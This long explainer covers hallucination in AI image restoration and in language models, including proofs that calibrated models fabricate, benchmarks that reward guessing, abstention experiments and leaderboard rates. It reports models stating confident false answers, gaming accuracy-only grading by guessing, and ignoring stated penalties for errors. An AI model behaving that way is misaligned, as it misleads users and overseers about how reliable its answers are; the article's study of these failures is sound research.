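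Cohen and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy power, a measure of spread from information theory. If Y is the degraded picture, h(X|Y) is the entropy of the original X given Y, and d is the number of values in the picture, the inherent uncertainty is

N(X|Y) = (1 / 2πe) · exp(2h(X|Y) / d)

For one pixel whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, the entropy power N(X|Y) equals the variance s². It depends on what the blur destroyed and is the same for every program. A program's uncertainty is the entropy power of its error, X′ − X, given Y. Cohen and colleagues proved that this uncertainty is at least twice N(X|Y) when the output is perfectly realistic. Given Y, such an output is independent of the truth and has the same entropy power, N(X|Y), and the entropy power of the difference between two independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers.

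They also found a lower limit for programs that are only partly realistic. Let P measure how far the distribution of outputs is from that of the possible originals, with 0 meaning perfect realism. (P is a Rényi divergence, one of several standard ways to compare distributions.) The uncertainty is then at least η(P) · N(X|Y), where

η(P) = 2e^(2P/d) − √((2e^(2P/d) − 1)² − 1)

This factor is 2 at P = 0 and falls toward 1 as P grows. It falls fastest at the start, to 1.53 when 2P/d is 0.1, so giving up a little realism lowers the limit considerably.

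The theorem holds for any kind of image and any program, provided that the degradation permanently destroys information and the possible originals vary continuously. It does not mean that a realistic program invents twice as many details. The digit example has only two possible originals, so the entropy power is zero and remains zero when doubled, but the error rate still rises from 40% to 48%.

Cohen and colleagues tested programs that enlarge photographs fourfold and diffusion models that fill in missing areas. None had both low uncertainty and high realism scores, and distortion rose with uncertainty. These results fit the theorem but do not test it directly, because the main experiments used an upper bound on entropy, calculated from the spread of the errors. Entropy itself is very hard to estimate for whole images.

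### Showing more than one answer

Both trade-offs apply to a program that returns a single picture. A program that shows several candidates can give its user more information. In the digit example, five random draws include both a 3 and an 8 about 91% of the time, and a user who sees both knows that the blurred digit could be either. Other systems display an uncertainty map beside the picture, marking where the candidates differ, or give a range for each pixel. Developers can set these ranges with a method called conformal prediction, which uses pictures with known originals to make the ranges contain the true values at a chosen rate.

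A map's reliability depends on the candidates it is based on. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) warn in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that a generative model can produce realistic pictures that are not among the true possibilities. If its candidates all share a false detail, the map will show high confidence in that detail.

The theorems limit what the best possible programs can do, so some sharp pictures can still be more accurate than some blurred ones. Most programs can still be improved to produce pictures that are both sharper and more accurate. Better data also helps. If a second photograph cuts s² to a tenth of its old value, a realistic draw has an error of 0.2 times the old s², much less than the most accurate guess had before.

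### Details that leave no trace in a scan

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner records spatial frequencies, which range from broad shapes to fine edges, and software turns them into a picture. Recording fewer frequencies shortens the scan but leaves the software more to fill in. In *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (2026), AI reconstruction reduced the pixel width in most images from 0.4 to 0.2 millimetres, while the total scan time fell from 10 minutes 14 seconds to 9 minutes 30 seconds.

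Iagaru and colleagues worked out how large a false detail can be for any reconstruction software. If two realistic originals fit the same data, any reconstruction must differ from at least one of them by at least half the distance between them. A program that reproduces one of them perfectly is wrong by the full distance when the other is the true original.

They demonstrated this with handwritten digits shrunk from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12. They trained three copies of a network to restore the digits, one without noise and two with different amounts of it, and left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. The copy trained without noise restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the 1s, 3s and 4s, because no two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same picture. Noise makes it harder to distinguish small pictures that are nearly alike, so the copies trained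 with noise produced false digits, and the one trained with more noise produced more of them.

In one case, the network turned a 4 into a 9. The researchers then shrank that 9 and restored it 50 times with fresh noise, and the network correctly returned a 9. The shrunken 9 looked nearly the same as the shrunken 4, so restoring the 9 reliably meant getting the 4 wrong. The lack of 4s in training probably made the mistake more likely, but the copy trained without noise had never seen a 4 either.

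Iagaru and colleagues studied brain scans recorded eight times faster than normal. They pasted details from one person's image into another's, keeping only the part of each detail that the faster scan would not record. A cyst on the pineal gland survived almost unchanged, as did some blood vessels. The altered image looked realistic and gave nearly the same scan data as the original. A standard network returned nearly the same image for both, without the cyst, so it would have erased the cyst if the patient had really had it. A mass from another scan lost much of its shape because the faster scan does record part of it. A program whose output fits the data could not have invented that mass in its original form.

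The same procedure can test a reconstruction when no original exists. A radiologist who doubts a spot can replace it in the image with ordinary tissue. If the new image still fits the scanner's data and looks like a real brain, the data cannot show whether the spot is there. The test requires a linear mathematical description of how the scanner turns anatomy into data, and someone to judge whether the new image looks real.

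Evidence from clinics is mixed. Iagaru and colleagues quote a study of accelerated brain MRI with Deep Resolve Boost, an AI reconstruction product. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts. An artifact is any visible fault, so this figure doesn't measure how often the software invented anatomy. But in two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations confirmed that there were no lesions there.

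*Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* (2025) reports more reassuring results. It compared the volumes of parts of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, in standard scans and in scans reconstructed with the same product. The volumes differed only marginally, and the differences did not interfere with detecting disease in individual patients. Both findings can be true, because a small false mark hardly changes the volume of a whole structure.

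### Finding false structures

Small false marks hardly change the usual scores for image quality, because these scores average over the whole image. Marking the errors by hand is also difficult. Two experts marked false regions in 50 images for *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), and their agreement was only 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

HalluGen avoids this problem by creating errors on purpose, so their locations are known from the start. It is based on a diffusion model that restores brain scans. At each step, the ordinary model adjusts the picture to fit the data better. HalluGen also alters a few small patches to introduce errors, while the model's training on real brains keeps them looking like tissue. It makes an intrinsic error by pushing a patch away from the data, and an extrinsic one by pushing a patch away from the true original while keeping it consistent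 with the data. The two terms have roughly the same meanings here as they do for summaries.

The team made three restorations of each of 1,450 brain images, one ordinary and one with each kind of error, for a total of 4,350. Two experts tried to tell the altered restorations from the ordinary ones and were right only 50.5% of the time.

The team then tested whether common quality scores rate the altered pictures lower. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random altered picture below a random ordinary one, where guessing gives 0.5. LPIPS, a popular score that compares features extracted by a neural network, reached 0.51 for intrinsic errors and 0.50 for extrinsic ones. The team's own score, SHAFE, compares pictures patch by patch and gives most weight to the worst patches. Its three versions reached 0.76 to 0.82 for intrinsic errors and 0.72 to 0.75 for extrinsic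 ones. On 300 outputs from real restoration programs, these versions ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, while the best older score reached 0.58.

SHAFE needs the true original, which is unavailable in ordinary use, so the team trained a detector that needs only the restored picture and the degraded input. Its AUC was 0.91 for intrinsic errors and 0.77 for extrinsic ones. Extrinsic errors are harder to find because they are consistent with the input, so the detector can rely only on what it has learned about how brains look. On the real outputs, its AUC was 0.73. This figure is less certain because people labelled those outputs by hand and agreement between experts was low.

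*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at the US Food and Drug Administration, that compares each patch of a restored image with the same patch of a full-quality scan, starting with broad shapes and moving to finer detail. The method flags a patch if the two stop matching at too coarse a level of detail. The researchers set this threshold using false structures that experts have marked or that imaging theory predicts.

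Kc and colleagues give the example of a network that enlarges CT scans fourfold. It showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one continuous loop, and added a structure that looked like plaque. Neither error is apparent without the real scan for comparison. They argue that studies with human readers do not solve this problem, because such studies test how well people find particular things, such as a subtle lesion, and false structures are unpredictable.

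On 188 images from one patient, the method flagged 3.7% of patches as possible false structures when the images had the smooth style used in the network's training, and 6.5% when they had a sharper style. Kc and colleagues attribute the increase to the unfamiliar style, but when they trained a second network on sharp images, the method still flagged more patches in sharp images (7.5%) than in smooth ones (4.2%). Sharp images may be harder to restore, or more likely to trigger the method. The flagged patches are candidates for an expert to check, and the method missed some false structures. It also found false structures in images from an older reconstruction technique that uses no AI, so the problem is not limited to neural networks.

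### Enhanced images as evidence

In criminal cases there is often no better recording to compare a restored image with. Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels* describes *State of Washington v. Puloka*, a triple-murder case over a 2021 shooting. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone, but the video was blurry. The defence hired a videographer to sharpen it with Topaz Video AI, then asked to show the result to the jury. The videographer did not know what videos the software had been trained on. A forensic analyst for the state testified that the software had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16, adding information to the original images and removing some.

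The factor of 16 is less important than it sounds, because enlarging the video with an ordinary formula would also mean calculating about 15 of every 16 pixels. But the formula uses only the recorded pixels, and another analyst can repeat the calculation, while Topaz Video AI also relies on patterns from other videos.

In March 2024, the judge excluded the enhanced version because forensic video analysts had not accepted the technique. The judge wrote that it used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The jury saw the original video and convicted Puloka. Resch found no published US decision that approved such a video as trial evidence. He also cites Cohen and colleagues' theorem as showing that models necessarily become more uncertain as their pictures look more real. This overstates the theorem, which sets a limit on the best possible program and does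 not measure the errors in a particular video.

Enhanced images have also misled police. After the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the FBI released photographs of a suspect, and people asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to enhance them. PolitiFact reported that Grok replaced a US flag design with a white patch of random shapes and changed the shape of the man's sunglasses. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, shared one enhanced picture as a "much clearer image of the suspect". It later posted a correction which, according to CBS News, acknowledged distortions in the clothing and facial features, the details people would have used to recognise the man.

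In January 2026, immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse, and an AI-enhanced frame from a blurry video spread online. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) notes that an agent's head and hands were missing and that a leg had merged into a gun on the ground. *Social media users spread AI-manipulated image of Alex Pretti holding gun* (Briceño, 2026) rejects a claim that an altered image showed Pretti holding a gun and not a phone. AFP reported that Senator Dick Durbin, who wanted the government held accountable for the shooting, displayed an enhanced frame on the Senate floor. His office later said that staff had not realised it was edited. *AI-Altered Image Of Immigration Officers' Scuffle With Alex Pretti* (Thompson, 2026) observes that the false details were crisp where the original was blurry.

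Unlike the missing head, a believable face gives viewers no warning that the image may be wrong. After a shooting at an Idaho restaurant in August 2026, the New York Post published a supposed photograph of the gunman, crediting an X account that had called it "enhanced". Tuquero (2026), in *Alleged images of In-N-Out gunman Chad Williams have signs of AI manipulation*, reported that its facial features did not match those in a photograph from his college.

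Film-makers use the same kind of software with far less risk. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* notes that Topaz's software is widely used in cinematography, although the *Puloka* judge did not count this as acceptance by forensic experts. If a restorer sharpens a crowd scene in an old film, the faces in the back row only need to look like faces, because no one will use them to identify a suspect. Invented bricks on a distant wall in a holiday photograph likewise only need to look like bricks, unless a court later uses them to work out where the photographer stood.

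## Why language models state guesses that turn out false

Most answers contain more than one claim, and the chance that every claim is true falls quickly as claims are added. Suppose a chatbot writes a short biography and adds ten details, each 90% likely to be true, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that chance to 90%, each detail would have to be about 99% likely to be true. Errors often occur together, as when a chatbot confuses two people with the same name and gets several facts wrong at once. This clustering leaves more biographies entirely correct, but the average is still one false detail per biography.

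Compounding explains why long answers so often contain a mistake, but not why a chatbot states a doubtful claim when it could leave the claim out or write "I don't know". One reason is that models learn to imitate text that is full of facts nobody could guess. Another is that the tests developers use reward guessing.

### The cost of good prediction

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, rewards the model for matching the mix of statements in ordinary text. This can lead to errors, just as a program that fills in blurred digits so that each appears as often as it really does will be wrong more often than one that always picks the most likely digit. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model that matches the mix well will state some false facts, even if its training text contains none.

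Their proof concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. A text generator is calibrated if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability appear in ordinary text at that same rate, on average. Pretraining pushes models toward calibration, because a model that gives some group of texts too much or too little probability can predict better by rescaling that probability.

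The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala's example is a sentence saying that a named woman ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. Ordinary text contains many such sentences, and a phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction. But a program that writes whole sentences of this kind will mostly write false ones.

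### Judging text and writing it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to other kinds of error and to models that can answer questions with "I don't know". They compared writing valid text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Divide all plausible texts into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. A judge sees either a valid text drawn from ordinary writing or an erroneous one picked at random, with equal odds, and has to say which it is. Any language model can act as the judge, by calling a text valid if its own probability of generating that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts. The researchers proved that

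G ≥ 2J − |V|/|E| − δ

G is the probability that the model generates an erroneous text, and J is its error rate as a judge. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the cutoff and the share of ordinary writing that those texts make up.

The factor of 2 arises because the judging task shows valid and erroneous texts equally often. The judge accepts an erroneous text only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. The judge sees that text with a probability of only 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to G as to J. If the judge rejects valid texts that make up 30% of ordinary writing, this adds 15 percentage points to J, because the judge sees valid texts only half the time. A calibrated model must also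 put about 30% of its probability on texts below the cutoff. Valid texts can take up very little of that 30%, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to erroneous texts.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as with a birthday that never appeared in training. One date is valid and 364 are wrong. A model with no information about the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. As a judge, it therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. With δ at zero, the bound is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate when it picks a date at random is 364/365, also 99.7%.

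### Facts that appear once

Applying this to a whole class of facts requires estimating how many of them are missing from the model's training data. Kalai and Vempala used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It uses the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample missed. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate.

Suppose the training text states birthdays 1,000 times. Many of these statements repeat the birthdays of famous people such as Einstein, but 200 concern people whose birthdays are stated only once, perhaps in an obituary, so the singleton rate is 20%. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements would concern people whose birthdays the model has not seen. A calibrated model gives dates for such people about as often as ordinary text does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. Its overall error rate on birthdays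 should therefore be at least about 20%.

The errors involve birthdays that never appeared in the training data. The 200 birthdays that appeared once only indicate how common the missing birthdays are. A model can memorise those 200, so it need not get them wrong.

For arbitrary facts, the full bound holds with at least 99% probability:

G ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With perfect calibration and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion examples but less than 8% for a million, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large training sets. The proof also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. The researchers expect more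 errors where this assumption fails.

### Where patterns help, and where they should

Many facts, such as those of spelling, grammar and arithmetic, follow rules that a model can learn from some examples and apply to others. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on these. A country's capital is arbitrary, but capitals appear so often in the training text that their singleton rate is close to zero. In the late traveller's message, the train's delay follows a pattern, while the budget figure is arbitrary.

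Models also make mistakes when the answer follows a pattern. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials. It receives the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which obscure the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled the word and counted one D. Kalai and colleagues attribute such mistakes to a model poorly suited to the task, and they expect a better model to avoid them.

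The singleton rate does not account for invented references, one of the best-known kinds of fabrication, because authors publicise their work and most titles appear in several places. Yet when the researchers asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, each gave a different wrong title. The researchers suggest this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same training text would.

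Summaries are another exception. Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model should contradict or add to a document it is given, because a program could check each sentence against the document and remove the unsupported ones. A fact missing from the training text explains why a model has no figure for the traveller's budget, but not why its summary gives one.

### Why guessing pays

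Training after pretraining could teach models to admit when they have no answer. It has reduced false statements but not eliminated them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may score "I don't know" lower than an answer containing factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose their data, training methods and models, so a habit that raises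 scores, such as guessing, is likely to persist.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by comparing two OpenAI models on a test of factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. If each correct answer earned one point and each error lost one, o4-mini would average −0.56 points per question and GPT-5-mini −0.05.

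The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence target t, between 0 and 1, and state it with the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Cancelling −pt on both sides leaves p > t, so answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being correct exceeds the target. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) A guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 under ordinary grading, but 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 under the new rule.

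| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The target also limits how much a long answer should include. If any false claim makes the whole answer wrong, an answer at t = 0.75 can contain two independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true, because the chance that both are true is 81%. A third such claim would lower that chance to 73%, below the target, so it is better to leave it out. Making a claim less specific can also help, since "sometime in autumn" is more likely to be right than a particular date.

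Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea that the American SAT once used. The main changes Kalai and colleagues propose are to tell the model the penalty and to build it into the tests that developers already compete on. Without a stated penalty, a model that often abstains does best under some scoring rules and a model that often guesses does best under others, so their ranking depends on which rule the testers prefer. Stating the penalty lets one model do well under all of these rules, because it can guess when the rule favours guessing and abstain otherwise.

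The 2026 study tested how grading rules affect a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, in Gemini's case from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer competing on accuracy would have reason to drop it. When the researchers stated the grading rule and deducted one point per error, the safeguard raised every score, in Gemini's case from 0.46 to 0.55. It also helped when the researchers told the models to guess, because the models then picked the better of their two answers.

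### The structural rebuttal

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, only extends patterns in text. Where the training text is thin, the network computes a weak pattern but doesn't recognise that it lacks a fact. It has to produce some continuation, so it fills the gap with whatever fits. Rewarding "I don't know" would only teach it to produce that phrase in contexts like those where it was rewarded, and it would still have no way to tell when the phrase is appropriate.

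As evidence, they cite their own experiments with a "Licensing Oracle", an outside program that checks each proposed answer against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. The program let no false answers through on questions about American rivers and about philosophers. They report that without it, the model kept giving false answers even after prompting or further training had encouraged it to abstain.

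Kalai and colleagues also hold that predicting text produces errors before any test rewards guessing, and they mention a database as a way to avoid errors. The checker's perfect record shows that a complete enough database can screen answers about rivers, but not that a database is the only way to reduce fabrication. The checker also can't help with true answers that the database lacks. Although a model has to produce a continuation, that continuation can be "I don't know."

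Experiments can test the claim that a transformer has no internal sign of a missing answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used both answerable questions and questions that were unanswerable, either because nobody knows the answer or because the supplied text lacked the necessary information. Just before each model wrote its first word, the researchers compared its scores for the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of an abstention, such as "Unsure". The higher score correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

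The gap between the two scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance, and did better than chance for every model on every set of questions. But the scores still favored an answer for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range of 11% to 41% across models.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. The components that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Amplifying the second group made the models abstain more, but on answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones. A small separate network that took the activity of both groups as input did better. Its decisions were correct 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points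 more often than the models' own, and it cut the rate of needless abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%.

These results count against the strongest form of the rebuttal, because the networks contain a usable signal that an answer is missing but often fail to act on it. The signal might reflect the typical wording of unanswerable questions, but the small network also improved decisions by an average of 6.9 points on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Training does not have to settle the philosophical question of whether this signal counts as "uncertainty."

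The experiment did not cover answerable questions that a model gets wrong, such as the birthday of an obscure person. The rewording experiment by Kim, Gal and colleagues is the relevant evidence for those. In that experiment, signals inside the network were better indicators of persistent errors than the output was.

### Models that abstain or search

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* as a proof that fabrication is inevitable, though the title is easy to read that way. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. If ordinary text always gave a date for a birthday, this model would put all its probability on a reply that ordinary text never gives. Its miscalibration, δ, would then be 1, and the lower bound on its error rate would fall below zero. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and said "I don't know"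 to everything else would escape the bound in the same way. Kalai and colleagues conclude that errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining.

The bound therefore explains where errors come from, but it is a poor guide to how often a finished chatbot makes them. Later training can reduce errors by making the model imitate text less accurately. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards preferred answers, and less closely afterwards.

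"Calibrated" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. A model that names each possible birthday once in 365 tries is well calibrated as a generator, although it is nearly always wrong. A chatbot can be calibrated in the confidence it reports to the user without fabricating anything, either by saying it is 1/365 sure of a date or by saying it does not know.

Search lets a chatbot look up some facts it would otherwise have to guess, such as a birthday given in an obituary. Kalai and Vempala see their result as a reason to let models consult a database. But when a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess. Search also doesn't help a model count letters. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that no model can answer some questions, regardless of its size or how well it searches.

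### Whether new scores change behaviour

Confidence targets work as intended only if models respond to them. The four models in the 2026 study abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

Other studies found that models respond even less to penalties for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 leading models almost never abstained on mathematics, medical and science questions, even when the stated penalty rose from 1 to 100 points. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. A penalty of 100 points makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence, but the models answered almost everything. Telling them to use their confidence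 when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

Wang and colleagues then used an outside rule to decide whether each model should answer. The rule abstained whenever the model's stated confidence was too low to justify risking the penalty. On a very hard exam with penalties of at least 10 points, this raised all ten models' average scores. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost zero on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. So the stated confidence contained information that the models had not used. It was also too high, because every model still scored below zero, which is the score for always abstaining.

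A model that abstains more isn't necessarily following the confidence target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a target of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher target made them abstain slightly less.

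These models all predate the current generation, and the experiments changed only the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want developers to use the new scores when they train and select models, so training experiments test their proposal better. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gives models some credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit substantially reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. Changing the amount of credit shifted the balance between reducing wrong answers and maintaining performance.

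Teaching a model to follow any target seems harder. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, on about 2,300 trivia questions with targets of 0.5 and 0.9. The model should have answered more questions at an untrained target of 0.3 than at 0.5, but it answered 17% at 0.3 and 31% at 0.5. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but over 93% when Moon also asked it to reply in a few words. Ackermann and Emanuilov would predict something close to this, a habit of abstaining that depends on particular wording.

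Moon's other results are more encouraging. Training with four targets instead of two produced a model that answered 64% of questions at a target of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, although it still lost this caution when asked to be brief. After training on two other targets, a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored above zero at 0.75, up from below zero. Earlier researchers cited by Moon found that models trained for one fixed penalty can do well at high penalties, but that reinforcement learning can also leave a model abstaining from every question.

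An outside rule like Wang and colleagues' avoids retraining, but it needs good confidence estimates. Moon corrected a model's estimates using questions with known answers, then let it answer only when the corrected estimate passed the target. This worked well at a target of 0.5 when the known answers came from the same test. When they came from a different collection of trivia questions, the results depended on which collection supplied them. With one collection as the source, the models became so overconfident that at a target of 0.75 they would have done better by always abstaining.

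Outside a test, users rarely state how confident a chatbot should be before it answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that a wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than one about how much weight an elevator can carry. Even a chatbot that followed stated confidence targets perfectly would have to judge how harmful a wrong answer to its user's question could be.

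## How often current systems fabricate

Researchers separately test how often chatbots fabricate when they have a document to work from, when they have only what they learned in training, and when a file the user meant to attach is missing. A model that rarely fabricates in one of these situations can do so often in another. Developers also replace their leading models every few months, so many published rates describe models that few people still use.

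### Working from a document

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a business's own documents, has run a public leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023. Each model summarises the same articles, and a detection model called HHEM judges whether each summary is consistent with its article. Vectara later introduced a version meant to be hard enough for the most advanced models. Vectara does not publish the articles in that version, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

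*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a second judge from the same company. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a program finds documents and a model answers from them.) FaithJudge is a language model whose instructions include examples of hallucinations that people have marked in other outputs. These examples substantially improved its verdicts. It scores summaries, answers to questions about documents, and text written from tables of data.

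The examples also affect how FaithJudge treats harmless additions. If annotators marked "their son Johnny" as a hallucination, FaithJudge will probably label similar inferences the same way, giving the same summaries a higher hallucination rate than if the annotators had accepted it. A detector like HHEM depends on its training examples in much the same way, but it has to be retrained to change its standard, while FaithJudge needs only new examples.

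The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists fabrication rates for models from 2025 and earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate shown, 6.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 6.7%. The rates were 11.9% for GPT-4.1, 15.9% for GPT-4o, 16.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o had a much higher rate on FaithBench, 39%, probably mostly because that test uses deliberately difficult passages.

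Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages scores from four tests. Grounding covers answers based on a supplied document, Parametric covers answers from memory, Search covers answers found on the web, and Multimodal covers questions about images that also need outside knowledge. Gemini 3 Pro came first in December 2025 with an average of 68.8%. It scored 69.0% (±2.1 points) on Grounding and 46.1% on Multimodal.

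In the Grounding test, language models acting as judges first reject any response that does not adequately address the request. They then fail any remaining response that makes even one claim the document does not support. Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 31% of requests, a figure that includes both inadequate answers and unsupported claims. This is not evidence that it is less faithful than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 6.7% on FaithJudge, because the two tests use different tasks and rules for failing.

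### Answering from memory

For recall without a source, the most useful current figures come from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. Its benchmark, described in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, asks factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. There are 3,000 of them, according to Artificial Analysis, and the models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Each response is right (R), wrong (W), partly right (P) or not attempted (N). If these letters stand for percentages of all the questions, then

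accuracy = R

hallucination rate = W / (W + P + N)

net score = R − W

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest. The net score deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, which matches a confidence target of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

These results are from before Artificial Analysis added the models released in November 2026:

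| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 49% | under 5% | 4% | 46 or lower |

Artificial Analysis published the exact figures, and the approximate ones are calculated with the formulas. Argon's limits are based on its net score not being among the top three, the lowest of which was 46.

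Fable 5.1 led on accuracy but gave wrong answers more than four times as often as Carbon, which left over a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 got about nine more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for a student collecting ideas for a quiz, but it would not be for a pharmacist checking a dose.

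The same trade-off appeared between two versions of one model. On the benchmark's earlier question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% compared with 63.6%. Per hundred questions, that is 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change.

Two newer OpenAI models also guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. Fable 5.1 had reached 68% accuracy, so Astra presumably answered at least 68% of questions correctly. It would then have answered at most about 19% of all questions wrongly.

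A model can also get a very low hallucination rate by declining to answer. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* reports the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that is not among the leaders in accuracy.

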